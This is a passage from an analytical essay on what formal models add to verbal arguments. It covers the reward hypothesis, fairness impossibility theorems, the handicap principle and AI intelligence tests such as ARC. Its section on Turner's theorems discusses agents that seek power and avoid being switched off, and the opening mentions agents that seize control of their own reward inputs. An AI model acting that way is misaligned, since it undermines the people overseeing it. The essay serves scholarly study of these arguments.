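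In earlier work on a related problem, the two showed in 2011 that some kinds of advanced agents would maximise their rewards by taking control of their own inputs, like the rats in a 1954 experiment that could stimulate the reward circuits in their brains (Muehlhauser 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). This possibility is easy to overlook in a model where rewards simply arrive from outside the agent.

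The everyday concept of intelligence does not assume a wall between an agent and its environment. People already know that brains are part of the world, and they apply the word "intelligent" to creatures that get tired, get drunk and eventually die. Legg and Hutter introduced the wall when they put every problem into the format of reinforcement learning. Defenders of formalisation can fairly say that an assumption is easier to find and replace once somebody has written it down, as Orseau and Ring's work shows. But in this case formalisation mostly corrected a problem that earlier formalisation had created.

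### What the reward hypothesis takes for granted

The idea that every goal can take the form of a reward signal is older than Legg and Hutter's formula. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers now call the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Many in the field start from this hypothesis. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, assumes that it is valid but says it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment.

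Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through rewards. They considered Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on Bob's current situation and action but not on his past. They proved that Alice cannot convey some tasks this way, such as always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Bob's position doesn't show which way he was going, so a reward based on position and action cannot depend on whether he has turned.

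Painting two rooms shows the difficulty behind another of their examples. Suppose Bob paints the kitchen and then the hall, each in blue or white, and Alice wants the rooms to be different colours. She can set four rewards, for a blue kitchen, a white kitchen, a blue hall and a white hall. The two plans she likes, blue kitchen with white hall and white kitchen with blue hall, together use each reward once. So do the two plans she dislikes, all blue and all white. The liked plans therefore earn the same in total as the disliked ones, so she cannot make both liked plans earn more than both disliked ones. She can do so only if the reward for the hall depends on the colour of the kitchen.

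Such tasks are not rare. For a range of small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours at a time and checked whether any Markov reward would single them out. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no such reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable behaviours had less in common. They also found an efficient method that either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Finally, they proved that even when each of several environments has a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working.

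In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and his colleagues worked out exactly which goals fit Sutton's slogan. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and over gambles between histories. Given their reading of the slogan, a reward based only on the latest experience can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. People who think that justice and mercy cannot be compared do not meet this condition.
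- Transitivity: the agent's preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. Allais's choices violate this.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ that depends only on the experience, but never reverses it.

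The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and they are enough to guarantee a kind of reward. We can give every history a utility and let the reward for each step be the change in utility it brings, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating such a reward might require remembering the entire history perfectly. The fifth condition is needed for the reward to depend only on the latest experience.

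Alice's taste in paint fails the fifth condition because she prefers a white hall after a blue kitchen but another colour after a white one. A strong preference for steady results can fail it too. Someone with that preference will choose the smaller of two prizes if they have just won one, and the larger if they have just won nothing. In both cases, it helps to include the relevant part of the past in the description of the present.

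Independence causes more serious trouble, which a longer memory does not cure. Suppose a taxi company wants as much profit as possible, provided that the average delay is no more than 10 minutes. It can run three kinds of service:

| Service | Profit per trip | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 10 minutes |
| B | $3 | 15 minutes |
| C | $2 | 5 minutes |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each trip has an even chance of being type C. If the remaining trips are type A, the company averages $1.50 and 7.5 minutes. If they are type B, it averages $2.50 and exactly 10 minutes, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers B for the higher profit. Mixing in C has reversed the preference, so independence fails and no single reward can express the company's goal exactly. Bowling and his colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such goals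 fall outside what they mean by goals and purposes.

Even without the formal result, critics had long suspected that a single number cannot capture every purpose, and they could have thought of the taxi company. The result adds that, on this reading of the hypothesis, the five conditions are both necessary and sufficient. A critic can now say which condition a goal violates, and a defender of the hypothesis knows that no further condition is needed. Anyone who had accepted Sutton's hypothesis in full generality was committed to all five conditions, though most of them had probably never thought about independence. This supports the defenders of formalising more directly than the case of intelligence does, because the conditions follow from the hypothesis's own words about expected values, totals and a single number.

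The reply is that somebody first had to choose a formal meaning for "goal". *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) counts three recent papers that give necessary and sufficient conditions, each for a particular type of task and reward. The choice of meaning can determine whether an example shows a limit on what rewards can express. Abel and colleagues describe a task in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a situation he never reaches. No reward can convey this, and they count it as such a limit. Bowling and colleagues answer that two versions of Bob who differ only in that situation produce exactly the same history, so preferring one of them is not a goal in their sense.

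People do care about what someone would do in situations that never arise. For example, they may think less of a friend who would have sold their secrets, even though no buyer will ever come along. Whether this preference refutes the reward hypothesis depends on whether it belongs to "all of what we mean by goals", and we cannot determine that from the axioms.

### Two tests of fairness that conflict

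In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that a program called COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and judges see the estimate when they decide whether to release someone before trial. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021), among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated black people as high risk 1.9 times as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and several academics replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. They argued that the right test was whether a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups, which it did.

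Neither side's figures were wrong. The hidden assumption was that a fair program could pass both tests, so that failing either was a defect somebody could fix. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is generally false when the groups reoffend at different rates. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- the base rate p, the share of people who reoffend;
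- the precision v, the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right;
- the miss rate m, the share of reoffenders whom the program rates as low risk;
- the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates as high risk.

In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the program rates (1 − m)pN of them as high risk. These correct ratings make up a share v of all high-risk ratings, so there are (1 − v)/v wrong ratings for each correct one. To get the false-positive rate, multiply these and divide by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend:

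False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the program never makes a false accusation or never catches anyone. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
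| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high risk in the first group as in the second, although high-risk ratings are correct equally often in both groups and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. To lower that chance to 5% in the first group while keeping 80% of high-risk ratings correct, the program would have to miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

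In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, and by the same equation this widens the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give each person a probability of reoffending. They considered three conditions. The first is that each score matches the reoffending rate within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. They observed that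 all three seem to be versions of the requirement that a score work equally well for everyone, so one might hope to meet them together.

Simple algebra shows why this usually fails. If the scores are accurate in the first sense, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let reoffenders average x and non-reoffenders y in both groups. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same. Averages of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, are possible only if exactly half the group reoffends. The one exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results apply whether the scores come from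 a program or a human judge.

A single example with 2,000 imaginary defendants, which takes only arithmetic, would have been enough to make both sides doubt their assumption. It would have left open whether a cleverer program could avoid the conflict, but the general proofs rule that out. Several researchers also reached similar results at about the same time from somewhat different definitions, so the conflict doesn't depend on one author's choice of formula. Informal argument had stalled because both sides relied on an unstated premise, and a short derivation showed that it was false, which is very close to what Suppes predicted.

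### What the fairness theorems leave out

Chouldechova herself warned that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) object that, before proving anything, researchers define fairness for a piece of software separately from the people and institutions that use it. They describe five traps that follow from this. One is the Formalism Trap, described in lecture slides from George Mason University as a failure to account for the full meaning of social concepts such as fairness. Another is the Portability Trap, which is using a tool designed for one social setting in a different one.

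Chouldechova mentions a US federal court risk score meant to guide efforts to prevent reoffending, so a high score may bring a person help rather than a harsher penalty. Her equation holds for this score too. But a wrong high-risk rating may do the person some good, and the people with a reason to complain are the reoffenders whom the score missed. Which error is unfair depends on how the score is used, so it can't be determined from the numbers alone.

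The formal versions also need a definite record of who reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, the groups' base rates will differ even if their conduct does not. The theorem remains true of arrests, but reading it as a theorem about crime assumes that arrests reflect crime equally well in both groups, and the mathematics does not expose that assumption.

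Green argues that the impossibility results arise because researchers look only at the moment of decision. He compares this with a college that judges all applicants by their grades and test scores. If it treats applicants with similar records alike, it meets a formal standard of equality, but it also passes on any inequality in their schooling. He thinks reformers concluded from the theorems that they could only choose one definition of fairness or trade several off against each other. He recommends reducing the social disparities that lead to different base rates, and reducing the harm a bad rating does to people.

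Both proposals are consistent with the theorems. The first relies on an exception the theorems allow, since the tests of fairness stop conflicting when the base rates are equal. The second leaves the conflict in place but makes its consequences less severe. Green's criticism is fair when applied to people who treated a result about risk scores as a result about justice, but less fair to Kleinberg and colleagues, who said they were not recommending how to handle the conflict. A judge deciding on bail tomorrow still faces the conflict, but a legislature deciding what should happen to defendants over the next twenty years doesn't have to take the base rates or the penalties as given.

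## Whether formal models have corrected arguments or produced useful tests

The fairness theorems settled one point within months, but it can take decades to find out what a formal model has achieved. Researchers have used formal models to test two verbal arguments, one about peacocks and one about machines that seek power, and others have since re-examined those models. Researchers have also tried to turn several definitions of intelligence into tests.

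### The handicap principle

Peahens seem to prefer males with large, conspicuous tails. If they take a large tail as a sign of health, it is puzzling that sickly males don't grow one too. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the tail is reliable because it is a burden, so a male who has survived with it has passed a test. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later extended it to all signals between animals. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) reports Richard Dawkins's objection that by this logic selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye.

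John Maynard Smith made the more precise objection that sons inherit the burden as well as the health. Suppose half of all males are healthy. With a small tail, 80% of healthy males and 40% of sickly ones survive. With a large tail, 60% and 10% do. Six out of seven surviving males with large tails are healthy, compared with two out of three with small tails, so a large tail indicates health. But if sons inherit their father's health and his tail, only 53% of the sons of large-tailed fathers survive, compared with 67% of the sons of small-tailed fathers. A peahen who prefers large tails therefore does worse unless her sons' tails win them enough extra mates, which was Ronald Fisher's older explanation, not Zahavi's.

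If large tails killed nearly all sickly males and hardly any healthy ones, females would benefit from preferring large-tailed males. Maynard Smith recognised that verbal argument could not settle the matter. Three early models tested Zahavi's version, and none supported it.

In a two-page letter in 1977, Zahavi suggested instead that males might adjust their display to their condition, because the same display harms a sickly male more than a healthy one. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, built a model based on this idea. Each male has a quality that females cannot see, and he chooses how much to display. Females infer his quality from the display. Grafen looked for a stable pair of strategies, in which no male would gain by displaying more or less and no female would gain by interpreting displays differently.

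In his worked example, a male of quality q who makes a display of size a survives with probability q^a, and the smallest possible display has size 1. Doubling the display from 1 to 2 lowers a healthy male's chance of survival (q = 0.8) from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of a fifth, and a sickly male's (q = 0.5) from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of half. If the larger display attracts one and a half times as many mates, the healthy male gains overall (0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96, up from 0.8) and the sickly male loses (0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, down from 0.5). Only the healthy male has a reason to make the larger display, so females can trust it as a sign of quality.

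Grafen proved that a stable and honest arrangement of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. Conversely, he argued that any stable signal of quality must be honest, must handicap the male that sends it, and must handicap worse males more. He concluded that this vindicated Zahavi's major claims.

The model also has consequences that are hard to foresee. Suppose that the worst male has a quality of 0.2, and that a male's number of mates rises with the cube of the quality females infer. Grafen's equations then give these results:

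| Quality | Display he chooses | Chance of surviving with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 |

The best male survives about as often as the worst, and the middling male survives much less often than either. A biologist who compared the survival of males with large and small displays could easily miss the harm that display does. Grafen warned against testing the theory that way, because better males can sustain larger displays. In the model, every male's display also depends on how bad the worst males are. If the worst male's quality is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the male of quality 0.8 has to raise his display from 6.9 to about 10, because he has to distinguish himself from more males below him.

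Grafen's paper changed biologists' minds. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting, and Dawkins revised his verdict on the handicap principle in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. The principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

### What Grafen's model showed

Penn and Számadó argue that the model supports Zahavi's 1977 suggestion but not the handicap principle, and that biologists confused the two for thirty years. According to the principle, signals are honest because they are costly or wasteful. In the model, males signal honestly because cheating would harm them more than it would benefit them.

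A simple case shows the difference. Suppose a large display brings any male 3 extra units of fitness from mating, and consider four possible sets of costs:

| Cost to a healthy male | Cost to a sickly male | Who makes the large display |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Only healthy males |
| 2 | 2 | Both |
| 0 | 5 | Only healthy males |
| −1 | 5 | Only healthy males |

In the second row every male's display harms him, but it gives females no information. In the third row the display is honest although no male suffers harm from it. In the last row it even benefits the healthy male, not counting the mates it brings, as exercise might. Harm to the male is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an honest display.

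Grafen's equations are compatible with this. They imply that a male would lose fitness by displaying slightly more than he does, but they do not determine the total cost of his display in fitness. According to Penn and Számadó, Grafen's positive totals come from a separate assumption, that the worst male's display has no cost. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out a general solution in which the total cost can take any value, including a negative one. In models where costs and benefits are additive, this is possible because raising or lowering a male's fitness by the same amount at every level of display changes his total cost but not his best choice.

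These critical papers share authors, so they don't count as independent confirmation. But other theorists had already shown the main result, that honest signals need not be costly at a stable equilibrium, by 2001, and most biologists paid little attention to it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "handicap principle" means. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022) observes that some researchers took Grafen's model as the new standard for interpreting Zahavi, who had used his handicap terminology for several distinct ideas. If the term just means that cheats incur higher costs, Grafen did vindicate the principle. But the name affected what people studied. Many biologists measured how much energy animals spend on their signals and debated how high the figure had to be, although Grafen's model makes no prediction about that. Very few tested its actual prediction about how costs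 change when a male exaggerates. This is close to what Romer called mathiness, because a proof about one quantity gave credibility to a claim about another with the same name.

Economists had already reached nearly the same condition in the 1970s, when Michael Spence explained how a degree can show employers that an applicant is able even if studying teaches nothing useful. This works if studying is a greater burden for less able people. Grafen knew of this work but thought biologists and economists had little to learn from each other. The agreement suggests that the condition does not depend on the details of animal courtship. It supports the claim that signals must burden weaker signallers more, but not Zahavi's belief that signals must be wasteful.

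A proof that a stable arrangement exists also does not show that evolution will reach it. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated a standard signalling game in which both handicap signalling and partly honest signalling were possible, and found that evolution was far more likely to produce partly honest signalling. Penn and Számadó add that Grafen's models never answered Maynard Smith's original question, because a male's quality is not inherited in those models.

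*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) proposes that when signallers and receivers have conflicting interests, signals are honest if and only if better and worse signallers face different trade-offs. Zahavi had already written in 1977 that worse males might incur higher costs. The mathematics added a proof that this can keep signals honest, the unexpected pattern of survival, and eventually the discovery that the total cost is irrelevant. Early models showed that a version of Zahavi's idea could work, which critics had thought impossible, and later models showed that it was a mistake to take this as proof that he was right.

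### Do most goals give an agent a reason to seek power?

Several writers on AI have argued that a highly intelligent agent would seek power whatever it ultimately wanted, because resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal. Others replied that this projects human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to resolve the dispute by proving what agents with various goals would do.

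Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to a single outcome, or right, which keeps three outcomes open. We don't know how much reward it gets for each, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution. If ties are impossible, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so going right is best three times in four. The agent is therefore likely to go right even if it has no desire for freedom or survival.

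The argument also works without random draws. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes, and in 18 of them the 10 is on the right. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function, rearrange which situations get which rewards, and count the rearrangements that favour each action. They prove that if the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, at least as many rearrangements favour going right as going left. If the right also offers something extra that could be worth having, then for some reward functions more rearrangements favour going right.

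"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a situation as the reward it could obtain from there by acting perfectly, averaged over many possible reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward for the present situation, which the agent can't affect, and rescales the result so that long futures do not make it infinite. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome has a power of 1/2, an agent with a choice of two has 2/3, and an agent with a choice of three has 3/4.

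One theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over a very long time. Many models represent being switched off as a single situation that the agent can never leave. The agent could usually end up in many other situations instead, so most rearrangements of the rewards make it best to avoid being switched off. For the same reason, most reward functions in a version of Pac-Man without its usual score make it best not to run into a ghost straight away.

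A counterexample in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that the definitions alone do not guarantee that agents tend to seek power. One action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the action that leads to more power is the better choice only a third of the time. The same numbers arise if one road reaches A, B or C, and another reaches only B or C, but sooner. If only the destinations carry rewards and the agent cares slightly about arriving early, it takes the first road only when A is best. Otherwise, that road is just a slower way to reach B or C. The formal claim therefore rules something out, and a careful person arguing in words could easily have missed the exception.

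The result depends heavily on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. If the modeller describes the left-hand outcome in more detail, as four outcomes among which the agent can choose, left becomes the best choice four times in seven. Sometimes there is an obvious way to count outcomes, as in a video game, but not for a company or a government.

### Other assumptions about goals and power

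In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the same argument. He also supposed that an agent's desires are random, and found that it would tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other things the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed, such as acquiring resources.

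Even an agent with no dislike of risk can have a preference for leaving less to chance. Suppose it can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and its value for each of the four is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, and averages are less often extreme, so it is the best option only about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. An attempt to seize power usually leaves a great deal to chance, so this bias can work against the preference for more choices. Gallow concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

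In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubted that it predicts much. Often we cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, whether a key to the library or a key to the armoury gives an agent more power depends on its goals. The claim is most informative about the most capable agents. If an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the difficulty largely disappears, because such power would let it achieve almost any goal.

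Turner has since criticised how people use his paper. He wrote on LessWrong that he sometimes fantasised about retracting it, in case it misled people into thinking that optimal behaviour is a practical guide to what training produces. In the paper, he and his co-authors had acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers do not pick rewards at random, though they expected their main conclusions to generalise. A theorem that counts all rearrangements of rewards equally gives little information about the few that a company would actually use, or about what a system learns from them.

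The formal work corrected the objection that only a machine with human drives could have a reason to avoid being switched off. It also replaced the phrase "most goals" with a statement whose assumptions people can examine one by one. By examining them, Gallow and Tarsney reached more cautious conclusions. Whether real AI systems seek power depends on how they are trained, which none of these proofs describe.

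### Legg and Veness's approximation

In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built a prototype test of universal intelligence. Because nobody can compute an environment's complexity, they generated environments as random programs, one symbol at a time, in a very small programming language. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simpler environments automatically count for more, without anyone having to find the shortest program for each.

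They ran each agent in a large sample of these environments, cut off programs that took too long, and averaged the rewards. The result is an estimate, and quadrupling the sample roughly halves its random error. The agents included one that acted at random, several standard learning programs, and a program that approximates AIXI. The ranking was broadly what they expected, with the random agent at the bottom and the approximation of AIXI at the top.

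This method could not have come from the one-sentence definition of intelligence, because "a wide range of environments" does not specify how to draw a sample. However, the ranking depended on the researchers' choice of programming language and mostly confirmed what they already believed about these agents. Developers of today's leading AI systems do not report scores on the test. An environment generated from a random string of symbols rarely tests whether an agent can read a contract or repair a program.

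### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that testing skill is the wrong approach, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

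His formula considers each task and each course of training that would bring the system to a required level of skill. In outline, it uses this fraction:

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's measure then averages the fractions, giving more weight to likelier courses of training and more valuable skills. Suppose two systems learn a game equally well, and the difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first had prior knowledge of 0.2 and experience of 0.1, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The second had the same prior knowledge but experience of 1, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.5. A test of skill would score them equally, but by Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent.

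Chollet defined all three quantities using the lengths of shortest programs. Difficulty, for example, is roughly the share of the task's best solution that the simplest solution to the training examples doesn't explain. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so his formula has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's.

He published a set of puzzles with the paper, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

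An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles that a system solves within a fixed number of attempts, and it is not calculated from the formula. Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured how hard it was to generalise from the training puzzles to the test puzzles. The definition guided the design of the puzzles, but through ideas that he could also explain in words. Oldenburg and colleagues count ARC among the attempts to measure a single general intelligence, so a consistent pluralist would not accept its scores as a ranking.

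### What near-complete ARC scores imply

AI systems have improved quickly on the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $0.52 per puzzle. The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on it, with two attempts allowed for each answer.

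ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the aim, and the score partly depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. That brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency. People can solve all the games, but the best score by a leading model was 0.50% at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July.

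According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the games. It scored 99.9% with another setup, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

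Chollet's formula helps explain why the two figures mean different things. Any useful structure that engineers build into the surrounding software counts as prior knowledge, which goes in the denominator, as does practice on similar games during training. The action count includes only actions taken during the test, so a system that had practised on a million similar games could get full marks and still have low intelligence by Chollet's definition.

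A near-complete score therefore shows that a system has the skill, but it neither refutes the definition nor shows that the system satisfies it. Showing that the system acquired the skill efficiently requires a separate measurement. Without one, a defender of the definition could dismiss every high score as the result of practice, and no result would count against the definition.

Unlike universal intelligence, Chollet's definition has led to a widely used series of tests. The mathematics contributed less than this suggests. It makes clear that knowledge and practice must both lower a score, but a careful reader could have learned that from Chollet's prose. Nobody has used the formula to calculate the intelligence of a leading AI system.

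### A definition taken from psychology

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used hardly any mathematics in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they derived ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's test results vary together. The ten include mathematics, reading and writing, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score.

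On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both did very badly at storing new long-term memories, which is useful to know because strong performance elsewhere can conceal it. A developer can see from the ten scores what the system lacks, which one low number from Legg and Hutter's formula would not show.

The total score is harder to defend because its equal weights are as much a choice as Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments, and can mislead. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it could not remember tomorrow what somebody taught it today. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and publish the separate scores alongside the total.

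A classification based on people may also not suit machines. Psychologists group abilities together when people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, and an AI system may have different patterns of strength and weakness. Still, the definition rests on evidence that existed before anyone applied it to AI. Neither Legg and Hutter nor Chollet had such evidence for their weights. The important mathematics was the statistical analysis of human test results. The formula for the total only averages the ten scores, adding nothing except a choice of how much each one counts.
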